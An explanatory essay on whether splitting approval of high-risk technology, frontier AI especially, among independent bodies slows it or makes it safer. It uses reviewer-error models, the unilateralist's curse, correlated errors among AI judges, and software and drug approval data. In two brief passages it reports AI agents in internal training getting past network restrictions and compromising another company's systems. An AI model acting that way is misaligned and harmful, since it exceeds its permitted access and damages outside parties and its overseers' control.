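# Does sharing responsibility among independent bodies slow high-risk technology or strengthen it?

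## What does it mean to distribute responsibility for a dangerous technology?

Distributing responsibility for a dangerous technology means dividing key decisions so that no single person both decides to go ahead and judges whether going ahead is safe. Governments and companies do this with reactors, new drugs, aircraft and large banks. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now write rules of this kind for themselves. People disagree about whether such rules mainly slow the work or keep it from going wrong.

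Suppose a frontier developer has a new model ready, and its testers report that it finds security holes in software better than any earlier model. That helps both people who repair software and people who break into it. The chief executive wants to release the model on Tuesday. If she decides alone, she can read the testers' summary, perhaps call two people she trusts, and decide the same afternoon. Everyone will know the decision was hers. But if she misreads the summary, or approves the release because she promised investors a launch this quarter, no one else can stop it.

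Under a different rule, an executive proposes the release, a safety committee examines the test results, and the board has to agree before any outsider gets access. Release is now an approval gate, a step that cannot go ahead until a named person or body agrees. The committee asks for one more test, which takes nine days, and the board meets the week after that. The model is released nearly three weeks late, and may or may not have a better safeguard as a result. If it later helps someone attack a hospital, the executive can say that the committee cleared it, the committee can say that it saw only what the executive's team supplied, and the board can say that it relied on both.

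### Four ways to share a decision

The company in the example uses vetoes in sequence. A veto is the power to stop a step, and when several bodies each hold one, any of them can stop the step alone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes rocket launches working this way. Someone polls every station in turn before lift-off, and one "no-go" holds the rocket without anyone having to persuade the others.

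A veto differs slightly from a required approval, because a body that must approve the work can stop it by staying silent, while a body with only a veto has to object. The difference also matters to the reviewer. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), guidance from the international body of bank supervisors, considers chief risk officers who sit on the committees that approve loans. These officers may later have to criticise loans they helped to grant, so some banks give them a veto but no power to approve.

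An adviser comments before a step is taken, but the decision-maker still decides and may ignore the advice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 makes advice one stage of a longer process, in which a safety group recommends, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision.

An auditor examines a developer's work and reports on it, but whether anything stops as a result depends on who reads the report. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside experts to check developers' safety and security claims against non-public information, and to compare the companies' practices with the relevant standards. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers with continuing, employee-like access. Rosenbacke and colleagues still class them as auditors, because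 working inside the company and having the right to publish do not give them the power to stop a training run.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight. In the management literature they review, control is the capacity to start, constrain or end an action, while oversight means watching what others do. They add that oversight prevents a failure only if someone can use its findings to exercise control. A veto is therefore a form of control, while advice and audits are forms of oversight whose value depends on whether whoever holds control is willing to act on them.

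Several developers working separately share responsibility in a looser sense. None needs another's consent, and each can copy, criticise or outdo the rest. This protects a field against one developer's poor judgement about which research to fund, since a rival can pursue the neglected line. It does little to prevent a dangerous release and may make one more likely, because any developer can release the technology alone. The least cautious developer therefore determines how soon the technology is released, whereas under a sequence of vetoes the most cautious party does.

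### Independence, and answering for the result

An extra reviewer adds little if the reviewer depends on the person under review. Independence depends on who appoints and can dismiss the reviewer, who pays, what information the reviewer can get, and where the reviewer's next job is likely to come from. The Basel Committee's rules for chief risk officers cover the first three. The board or its risk committee approves the officer's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget. If the officer loses the post, the bank discloses it publicly and discusses the reasons with its supervisor. The officer has access to all necessary information and runs no business that earns revenue. To address the influence of future jobs, Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction.

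According to NASA's *IV&V Overview*, the people who independently verify and validate the agency's software choose for themselves which parts to examine. A reviewer who sees only what the developers put forward is not very independent, even with secure pay and tenure.

Some committees look like a check but lack most of this. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of four company officers: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores AI companies' safety frameworks, which are their published rules on which risks require which safeguards and who decides. It gave G42 90 per cent on having a risk committee and zero on naming an owner for each risk.

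Reviewers of frontier models probably can't be fully independent, because the people able to do the work have often worked for a developer or will later. Reviewers who share data, assumptions or incentives also tend to make the same mistakes. These correlated errors limit how much adding another approver lowers the chance of a bad decision.

Having a duty is also different from answering for it. A member of the safety committee has a duty to read the test results, but she answers for it only if somebody can later ask why she missed a warning, judge her explanation and act on that judgment. Bovens's 2007 paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability in roughly this way: an actor must explain and justify conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge, and the actor may face consequences. Under the Basel Committee's guidance, a bank's board may delegate functions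 to its committees, but it cannot delegate its responsibilities, so it still answers for the work.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person on every consequential decision, but warn that recording a name serves no purpose if the record can't change anything. They also warn that when personal exposure is too great, people choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

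### Three steps that approval can cover

An AI developer can place a gate at three points: a large training run, internal deployment and public release. A large training run is the long, expensive computation that builds a model by adjusting it to fit huge quantities of data. Internal deployment is the company's use of the model in its own work, such as writing code or helping build the next model, often before the public knows the model exists. Public release gives outsiders access through a website, a paid connection or, for some models, a file that anyone can download and that the company can't recall.

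*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, restricted access and hosting by the developer among the options for releasing a model, so the decision need not be a plain yes or no. But a check at release alone comes late, because a model can cause harm before then. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that governments and the public have little view of what companies do with their models internally, so the outside scrutiny that often pushes a company to fix a public product is missing.

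Some rules now cover all three points. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of July 2025, part of the voluntary code that accompanies the European Union's AI law, calls for developers to explain how they decided to proceed with a model's development, market release or use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 likewise mentions approval for continued development and internal use separately from approval for deployment.

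### Does another party slow the work or protect it?

The first objections to adding approvers are that they take time and weaken ownership. Every added body has to read, meet and ask questions. Each may also look less hard because others are looking too, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Finance has long had this problem. FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from a standards body for financial markets, warned that extra half-layers of control between a bank's business teams and its risk department can "dilute or fragment responsibility" and duplicate work. FMSB (2026) reported that problems may persist or recur where several teams share responsibility and nobody clearly holds it from end to end. That review is based on discussions with practitioners, so it shows that they recognise the problem but not how often it occurs. Competition strengthens the objection,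 since a developer that stops while its rivals continue could lose years of work without making the world safer.

Defenders of independent checks reply that a short delay now prevents a long one later. NASA holds that early independent review lowers total cost by reducing rework, and that it gives designers time to find a proper solution instead of a makeshift one. Its software handbook cites the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, where problems came to light well into operations although NASA's best engineers had worked on both. According to the handbook, reviewers with new tools and perspectives find faults that could endanger crews. NASA is describing the benefits of its own programme, and it gives no figure for the savings. Still, the National Academies observed in 1993 that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut independent checks when more are needed, which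 suggests that managers' reluctance is weak evidence that the checks are useless.

Both claims can be true of one company, as an invented example shows. Suppose a review gate adds three weeks to each of ten releases because review starts only when the previous step ends (serial review). The gate guards against a failure that would halt the work for a year. Counting only the developer's time, it saves as much time as it takes if it lowers the chance of that failure over the ten releases by 30/52, or about 58 percentage points, and few projects are that dangerous. If the reviewers instead work alongside the engineers (parallel review) and add only three days per release, the required reduction falls to 30/365, or about 8 points. Neither calculation includes harm to outsiders, and preventing that harm may be the main reason to have the gate for a dangerous technology.

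The two camps also agree on some points. FMSB wants the people closest to creating a risk to own it, and a separate team of experts to challenge them. The European Commission's code divides the work similarly. Executives such as the head of research own the risk, an executive with no role in research or product monitors it, a board committee or similar body oversees the process, and auditors report on whether the process is adequate. This agreement leaves open whether the challengers should have the power to stop anything.

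### What to count

Four measures allow a comparison between a lone decision-maker and a shared decision: time added, wrongful blocks, wrongful approvals and recovery after failure.

Added time is the easiest effect to observe. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They do not treat the comparison as a safety score, because a long review can still be a bad one.

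A wrongful block stops or delays a project that was safe, and a wrongful approval lets an unsafe one go ahead. For reviewers of a given skill, a stricter threshold reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful blocks. An approval that ends in disaster prompts an inquiry, but nobody can count the benefits of a product that was blocked, so the historical record probably understates wrongful blocks. Counting vetoes does not solve this because frequent stops may mean alert reviewers or careless engineers, so Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather know how many decisions changed after a challenge.

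Recovery after failure is the time an organisation needs to notice a problem, stop it, repair the damage and resume. In the 2026 incident, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. Another body with access might have shortened that delay, but it might also lengthen the repair if every correction then needs another meeting.

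All four measures describe single projects, but a field's progress over decades can differ from the speed of its projects. A gate might delay every product and still speed up the field, because customers and insurers trust products that have been checked, or because it prevents an accident that would make the public want the whole field shut down. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that broad and lasting adoption of AI needs credible scrutiny by independent experts. A gate might equally discourage people from proposing some projects at all. Rosenbacke and colleagues assert that surgeons, pilots, auditors and judges all sign for their decisions and are no slower for it, but they present no measurements, and three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions.

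The history of the devil's advocate shows how hard it is to judge the effect of an independent objector. For four centuries, the Catholic Church paid this official to argue against every candidate for sainthood. John Paul II stripped the office of its power in 1983, and he canonised more saints than all the popes of the previous five centuries combined. The devil's advocate may have been delaying good candidates, the Church may now be accepting weaker ones, or a pope who wanted more saints might have canonised them anyway.

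## What does another approver do to the chance of error?

With most real approval gates, as with the devil's advocate, nobody has an independent list of which decisions were right. A mathematical model avoids this problem because its builder decides which projects are good and can then count how many good and bad ones get through.

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, a 1985 paper by the economists Sah and Stiglitz, describes a simple model in which an organisation receives a stream of projects, some good and some bad. A reviewer approves a good project with probability p1 and a bad one with probability p2. Reviewers have some skill, so p1 is higher than p2, but they make mistakes of both kinds. If "good" means safe, 1 − p1 is the rate of wrongful blocks and p2 is the rate of wrongful approvals. Reviewers tell each other only yes or no, and one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's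 more likely.

### All, any or some

If every reviewer must approve, the chance that a project passes is p² with two reviewers and pⁿ with n, where p is p1 for a safe project and p2 for an unsafe one. Sah and Stiglitz call this arrangement a hierarchy.

If any one approval is enough, a project is rejected only when every reviewer rejects it, so it passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With two reviewers, this is p(2 − p). Sah and Stiglitz call this arrangement a polyarchy. The usual example is a market, where an inventor turned away by one firm can try another. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares the reviewers in a hierarchy to electrical components connected in series, and those in a polyarchy to components connected in parallel.

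A committee can also ask for some number of approvals in between. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the general formula for a committee of n members that needs at least k approvals:

h = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. The formula adds up the chances of exactly k approvals, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n. For two approvals out of three members, it gives 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

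In a hypothetical case, reviewers pass 90 per cent of safe projects and 30 per cent of unsafe ones, and 900 of the 1,000 projects they review are safe.

| Rule | Safe projects passed | Unsafe projects passed | Safe passed, of 900 | Unsafe passed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 30% | 810 | 30 |
| Either of two | 99% | 51% | 891 | 51 |
| Both of two | 81% | 9% | 729 | 9 |
| All three | 72.9% | 2.7% | 656 | 3 |
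| Two of three | 97.2% | 21.6% | 875 | 22 |

A second required approval cuts wrongful approvals from 30 to 9, but it also blocks another 81 safe projects. Even the lone reviewer blocks more safe projects (90) than unsafe ones (70), because safe projects are so much more common. The same will happen with any fairly good reviewer in a field where most proposals are harmless. A reviewer could still be worth having even if most of the projects they block are safe.

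### When a second approval pays

Whether 81 lost projects are a fair price for stopping 21 unsafe ones depends on what each is worth. Let s be the share of projects that are safe, G the gain from a safe project, and L the loss from an unsafe one. Sah and Stiglitz show that requiring both approvals beats accepting either one when

s · G · p1(1 − p1) < (1 − s) · L · p2(1 − p2)

Suppose both reviewers look at every project. The choice of rule matters only when one reviewer says yes and the other says no, which happens to a safe project with probability 2p1(1 − p1) and to an unsafe one with probability 2p2(1 − p2). Requiring both approvals rejects these split cases, while accepting either approval lets them proceed. The organisation should therefore require both if the split cases, taken together, would lose more than they gain.

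In the example, the reviewers disagree on 162 safe projects and 42 unsafe ones. That is about 3.9 safe projects for every unsafe one, so rejecting them all is better if an unsafe project does more than about 3.9 times as much harm as a safe one does good.

The same figure applies when a company with a single reviewer considers adding a second whose approval is also required. A single reviewer accepts half of the cases on which a pair would disagree, so performs exactly midway between the two rules. If reviews were free, a single reviewer would never be the best choice. Two reviewers who can each approve alone would do better if losses are small, and two who must both approve would do better if losses are large.

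Longer chains are easier to analyze using odds. The odds that a project is safe start at 9 to 1. An approval triples them, because a safe project is three times as likely to get one (0.9 against 0.3). A rejection divides them by seven (0.1 against 0.7). A project with two approvals and one rejection therefore has odds of 81 to 7, or about 11.6 to 1. Requiring a third approval blocks that project, which is worthwhile only if the harm from an unsafe project is more than 11.6 times the benefit of a safe one. This threshold triples with each further required approval, to about 35 for a fourth and 104 for a fifth.

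L is the average loss from releasing an unsafe project, and most such releases may do little harm. Suppose one in a hundred leads to a disaster, with a loss 10,000 times the gain from a good release. The average loss is then 100 times the gain, which justifies requiring four approvals but not five. An organisation that expects a larger average loss should want more approvals, while one whose failures lead only to refunds may want just one.

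Whether a second approval is worthwhile depends as much on the share of proposed projects that are safe as on the stakes. If 99 per cent are safe, the harm from an unsafe project must be about 42 times the benefit of a safe one to justify the second approval. If only half are safe, the second approval can be worthwhile even when the harm is less than half the benefit. A rule that suits experimental reactors could therefore be wasteful for routine software updates, even at the same company.

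People who argue over one approver or two tend to overlook a third option, which is to require two approvals out of three. This rule passes more safe projects and fewer unsafe ones than a single reviewer does. It also beats requiring approval from both of two reviewers until the ratio reaches 11.6, because the two rules give different results only for projects with two approvals and one rejection. So a company that can add a third reviewer cheaply has little reason to give two people a veto each unless the stakes are high. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that as a committee grows, the best number of required approvals grows too, but more slowly than the committee.

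These ratios leave out the losses from review and delay. Suppose each review, including its delay, causes a loss equal to 5 per cent of the gain from a safe project. The second reviewer sees the 84 per cent of projects that the first passed. With the loss from those reviews included, the break-even ratio for the second approval rises from 3.9 to 5.9.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Multiplying 0.3 by 0.3 assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to catch an unsafe project the first one approved as any other unsafe project. But if a test missed the danger, ten careful people who rely on its report can all approve the project.

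Correlation measures how closely the reviewers' errors coincide. At 0 they err independently, and at 1 they always give the same verdict on projects of the same kind. If each reviewer approves an unsafe project with probability p, two reviewers with correlation r both approve it with probability p² + r · p(1 − p). A lone reviewer who passes 30 per cent of unsafe projects can be compared with two such reviewers, who together pass 9 per cent if they are independent and 25.8 per cent if their correlation is 0.8. At that correlation, the second reviewer takes as long as an independent one would but stops only about four of every hundred unsafe projects.

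Reviewers who agree this often also block fewer safe projects, passing 88.2 per cent of them instead of 81. If the correlation is the same for safe and unsafe projects, the benefit and the harm of the second veto shrink together, and the break-even ratio stays at 3.9. But the cost of the review does not shrink. With the earlier 5 per cent cost included, the ratio rises from 5.9 to 13.9 as the reviewers become more alike. A second reviewer who thinks like the first blocks few extra projects, safe or unsafe, and mostly adds delay.

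The 0.8 correlation is only an illustration, but researchers have measured the correlation among AI models that act as judges. Developers increasingly use models to check other models' work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and the majority answer counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. At that level, about 17 per cent of unsafe projects would get past both reviewers in the example.

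Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of reviewers, k / (1 + (k − 1) · r), where k is the actual number and r is the correlation. Nine judges at 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges cannot raise the effective number above 1/r, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Differences in question difficulty explained only 6.8 per cent of the panel's shortfall. On all three sets of questions, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

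Sah and Stiglitz found that, in their model, enough fallible reviewers in the right arrangement could make perfect decisions, limited only by the cost of reviewing. That result fails if the reviewers' errors are not independent, so even a rich company cannot guarantee correct decisions by hiring more of the same reviewers.

Better reviewers may not help with this either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A model used as a judge also overrated weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers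 correct when it shared their mistake.

Newer models have replaced most of those that Kohli and Kim's team tested, and judging sentences is very different from judging whether a release is dangerous. Neither study tested human committees, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the judges being machines. It suggests that a developer should care less about how many people sign and more about whether any of them ran a different test, and that reviewers who choose for themselves what to examine, as NASA's do, are valuable.

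### Several developers, any of whom can release

This section has so far considered one organisation making one decision, but in frontier AI several organisations each make their own. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that in November 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the matter described internal debates about whether to release such models at all. If one company decides against release, the other can still go ahead.

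Sah and Stiglitz cover this case too. If m organisations each require n approvals, and any of them can act, a project goes ahead somewhere with probability

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ

Suppose five developers each have the same kind of unsafe system and one reviewer, who passes unsafe systems 30 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one developer releases its system is 83 per cent. With two reviewers each it falls to 38 per cent, and with three to 13 per cent. Five developers with two reviewers each are still more likely to release an unsafe system than a single developer with one reviewer, for whom the chance is 30 per cent.

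However, strict review at all five developers rarely keeps a safe system from the public. Even if each developer requires three approvals, at least one of them releases a safe system more than 99.8 per cent of the time, because all five are very unlikely to wrongly block it. The trade-off is therefore better for the public when every developer reviews strictly than when a monopoly does. An individual developer has less reason to favour strict review, because it still blocks 27 per cent of its own safe releases while a rival launches instead. If only one of the five adds a second reviewer, the chance of an unsafe release drops from 83 to 78 per cent, which may not seem worth the trouble.

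Correlated errors weaken a chain of vetoes, but they make an unsafe release less likely when each developer can act alone, because there is less chance of one outlier. If all five developers have exactly the same blind spots, they behave like one developer, and the chance of an unsafe release falls from 83 to 30 per cent. It also means that if one developer wrongly rejects a safe system, the others will probably reject it too.

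Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when each of several people can take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on a private estimate of whether the step would do good. If the step would do harm, someone may still overestimate its value, and the chance of that grows with the number of people. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits sent to Australia in 1859, something many others could have done but had not.

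The philosophers model an agent's estimate as the true value plus a random error. If a step's true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single agent wrongly thinks it worthwhile about 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about even. The bias comes entirely from letting the most favourable estimate decide, since no agent in the model is greedy, careless or prone to optimism. Replacing a reckless executive with a conscientious one therefore helps less than it might seem, as long as any of several conscientious executives can act alone.

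A similar curse affects groups in which any member can block a project, because the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. If seven reviewers like those in the earlier example all had to approve a project, they would stop more than half of safe projects, although each reviewer wrongly rejects only one in ten.

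Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The agents can pool what they know before anyone acts, or each can require a more favourable estimate than it would need if it were deciding alone. In a version of the model where true values and errors vary equally, the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations above zero for two agents and 1 for four. The agents can also hold a majority vote, or let one arbitrarily chosen member, such as the tallest, decide. This last rule does surprisingly well in the paper's calculations. It removes the bias because the tallest person is no more likely than anyone else to be an optimist, but it doesn't protect against that person's own errors. In practice, agreement among the people who could act has sometimes worked. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference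 the next year agreed on guidelines.

### Is acting alone really a curse?

Plenty of good things have come from people who ignored their peers, and Bostrom and colleagues admit that following their principle might not have made history better. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American documents on the war in Vietnam, when most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further. It points out that people already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to punishment for dissent, and that a general rule of deference would slow progress in all areas. In areas such as weapons technology, the essay argues, people understand the dangers well enough that well-meaning individuals are a minor part of the problem.

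*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) divides the cases more usefully, by whether society has safeguards against an individual's mistake. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, even if colleagues doubt it, because many later stages exist to find those side effects. Markets, courts and universities also make good use of people who are individually wrong. According to Armstrong, the curse matters most where such safeguards are missing: for small chances of enormous harm, in poorly regulated fields and with new technologies. Armstrong put future AI in all three groups but exempted the AI of 2016.

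This seems right, and it suggests that the number of approvals should depend on how easily the decision can be reversed. An engineer who starts a small experiment can be overruled next week. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't be undone because, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes, nobody can withdraw all the copies. If five developers can each publish weights, the most optimistic one makes a permanent decision for everyone. The problem is less severe for an online service, which the developer can shut off.

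A refusal may not last either. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer that holds back a model while others look for substitutes by building, stealing or waiting for a rival's release. The chance that a group has found one by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which it finds them. In the baseline, λ is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for the people who defend computer systems, so after a year of withholding, 61 per cent of these attackers and 50 per cent of defenders would have a substitute. Blocking the release could therefore hurt defenders more. But casual attackers have few other routes and would gain most from a release, and there may be enough of them to make withholding the better choice overall.

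Commey's rates are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, gives a rough indication. It found that two recent models with downloadable weights matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that holds, a developer that blocks its own unsafe model often delays the danger by months rather than preventing it permanently. The loss L that its veto avoids is then smaller than the full harm the model could do, unless defenders use the delay well.

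### What the model leaves out

In the model, a reviewer can only approve or reject a project. A real safety committee can also ask for another test or a stronger safeguard, which may make an unsafe project safe. Because the model leaves out such repairs, it probably exaggerates how many good projects a veto destroys and misses much of the good that an ordinary objection does. It also assumes that reviewers cannot share their evidence. A committee whose members explain their reasons can do better than one that only counts votes, although discussion takes time and may make the members' errors more alike.

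The basic model holds the mix of projects fixed as well. In their 1984 paper, Sah and Stiglitz expect people to propose the kinds of projects that are likely to pass. If engineers propose half as many unsafe projects because they expect two strict reviewers, that alone prevents 15 of the 30 wrongful approvals in the example. Engineers could also propose more unsafe projects, if they test less because they count on the reviewers to find the faults.

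Reviewers' own incentives are a larger gap. Sah and Stiglitz showed in 1988 that if reviewers all want what is best for the organisation, and each is right more often than not about both good and bad projects, each should report an honest opinion whatever the others do. The result takes each reviewer's accuracy as given, so it does not cover fear of blame or diffusion of responsibility, in which reviewers take less care because others are also checking. This loss of care can undo the whole benefit of a second reviewer. If two reviewers who must both approve a project each become lax enough to pass 55 per cent of unsafe projects, and their errors are independent, together they pass about 30 per cent, slightly more than one careful reviewer would have passed alone.

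Sah and Stiglitz note that their model also leaves out time. Serial review saves some effort because later reviewers never see what earlier ones rejected. But when most projects are safe, most of them reach the last reviewer. In the example, a sequence of three reviewers takes 2.58 reviews per project on average, compared with three if everyone reviews at once. The company saves 14 per cent of its reviewing effort, but every project it approves has to wait for three reviews in a row.

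## How much time does outside approval cost, and does the delay buy safety?

When a project needs three reviews in a row, most of the delay may come from waiting. Each committee might need only an afternoon to go through the test results, but the project might wait weeks for a place on each agenda. Only the reviewing can catch errors. The waiting delays safe and unsafe projects alike, so a company can shorten it without reducing scrutiny.

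### An afternoon's work and a month's wait

Suppose a safety committee meets every four weeks, can review four cases at each meeting and spends three hours on each case. Cases come in at random times, so even one that gets onto the next agenda waits two weeks on average. Between meetings, five new cases arrive 40 per cent of the time and three arrive otherwise. That is an average of 3.8 per meeting, so the committee can keep up in the long run.

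A backlog still builds up. A busy period adds one case to it, and a quiet period removes one if there is one. With r = 0.4/0.6, the long-run chance that exactly k cases remain after a meeting is (1 − r) · rᵏ, and the average is r/(1 − r), or two cases. Each remaining case waits another four weeks. This adds 2.1 weeks to the average wait when spread over the 3.8 new cases per meeting, for a total of about 4.1 weeks for three hours of attention.

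| Places per meeting | New cases per meeting | Average backlog | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.8 | 2 | 4.1 weeks |
| 4 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 6.6 weeks |
| 5 | 3.8 | 0 | 2 weeks |

If busy periods become slightly more common, raising the workload by less than 3 per cent, the average wait grows by about 60 per cent. A fifth place at each meeting would remove the backlog, since no more than five cases ever arrive at once. Two places would then be empty at most meetings, but the wait would fall by half. Weekly meetings with room for every case would cut the wait to half a week. Two further committees, each meeting every four weeks on its own schedule, would each add about two weeks even if they always had room.

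Few organisations know how much of their delay comes from waiting for outside approval. DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, recommends measuring how long changes wait for approval from outside bodies.

### A million changes to software

Software companies have unusually good data on approval because they change their products so often. At many of them, a change advisory board, a committee outside the team that wrote the code, must approve a change before it reaches customers. In DORA's surveys, teams that needed approval from such a board or a senior manager tended to deliver software more slowly. The surveys found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes.

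DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release larger batches less often. If fifty changes go out together and something breaks, engineers have more places to look for the fault. The survey data also supported this link. An approval process could therefore create some of the risk it is meant to control.

Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that an engineer at Morgan Stanley counted 81 steps to prepare and approve the documents for a single line of code. It also reports that, in DORA's 2019 survey, organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because DORA's measures of performance include how quickly and how often a team delivers, so a process that only slowed teams down would still lower their measured performance.

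The finding on failed changes may hide a benefit from approvals. DORA warns that companies often respond to unstable systems by adding more of them. If those approvals bring a high failure rate down to an average one, a survey would find no relationship between approvals and failures. The answers also depend on how teams rate themselves, and Toby Weston, who helped run the survey at Deutsche Bank, cautions in the same article that experienced teams may be harsher on themselves than less mature ones. One of his co-authors heads a company that sells tools for tracking software changes, and another leads DORA at Google.

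DORA recommends that a colleague review and approve changes during development, with automatic tests as support and extra scrutiny for changes that look risky. It objects to reviewers who are too far from the work to understand it and who arrive after it is finished.

*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, draws on operational records as well as opinions. It covers more than a million changes made in 2019, with figures from 23 banks, insurers and other financial firms. Change advisory boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Major changes still caused incidents 3.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for all changes.

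The boards reviewed the changes most likely to go wrong, so the higher incident rate does not show that they failed. A 90 per cent approval rate does not prove much either. If one major change in twenty were faulty, a board that approved 95 per cent of sound changes and stopped 70 per cent of faulty ones would still approve about 92 per cent overall. A year without any rejections is harder to defend, although a board can improve a change by sending it back for more testing, and engineers may withdraw weak proposals before the meeting. The FCA suspected that many boards worked more like "flight control", scheduling changes so that they did not conflict.

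Emergency changes offer a rough comparison because firms skip some of the usual checks to make them quickly. About 1.5 per cent led to a new incident, slightly less than the average. The skipped checks may prevent few incidents, but the figure may also be too low. The FCA notes that engineers often make emergency changes while an incident is already open, so they may not have recorded a new one.

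Other findings complicate the case against formal control. Firms with governance arrangements more than a year old had fewer incidents from changes, and so did firms that made smaller, more frequent releases. Firms that did more of their work by DevOps, the fast and heavily automated approach that DORA studies, had slightly more failures, but the FCA drew no conclusion from this difference because there were so few firms.

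### From reversible changes to irreversible ones

The average firm in the FCA's sample made 35,000 changes a year, or almost a hundred a day. When one goes wrong, engineers usually find out soon and can often restore the previous version. Fast feedback and easy reversal provide much of the protection that would otherwise have to come from a cautious approver. A company that publishes a model's weights can't rely on getting fast feedback or on easily reversing the release.

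Failure rates are also a poor measure of protection against disasters. At a failure rate of 1.6 per cent, the average firm would have about 560 incidents a year. If a board prevented one catastrophe a year and nothing else, the rate would fall by about 0.003 percentage points. No survey would detect that change, even though the board might be an excellent investment.

Part of the software evidence probably carries over. A committee that understands little of the work is unlikely to find its faults, however grave the decision. Slow approval also gives a frontier developer the same reason as a bank to make larger releases, with more changes between checks. Developers can avoid some of this by matching the review to the decision. A change to a hosted model that engineers can undo within an hour is close to what DORA studied, so a colleague's review plus automatic tests may be enough. A large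 training run or the publication of weights is more like some major changes that firms told the FCA they could not divide into smaller ones. The software studies cannot show whether outside approval is worthwhile for those decisions.

### Drugs and the pull of a deadline

A drug is closer to an irreversible release, because a regulator can stop its sale but can't undo the doses people have already taken. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Patients' groups and manufacturers complained for years that the agency took too long.

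In 1992, Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to decide on 90 per cent of applications by set deadlines. It had six months for drugs that promised a major improvement and twelve months for ordinary drugs, which was cut to ten in 1997. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, so patients got safe and effective drugs more than a year sooner. Because the fees and deadlines were introduced together, we can't tell from these averages how much of the gain came from more reviewers and how much from the deadlines.

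*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) shows that the deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. It tracks the monthly chance of approval for 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Among the most urgent drugs, one still under review was eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. Two months after the deadline, the chance had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before 1992 there was no such peak. For ordinary drugs, the peak came at twelve months while that was the deadline and moved to ten months when Congress shortened it. It is hard to think of a cause for this pattern other than the deadline.

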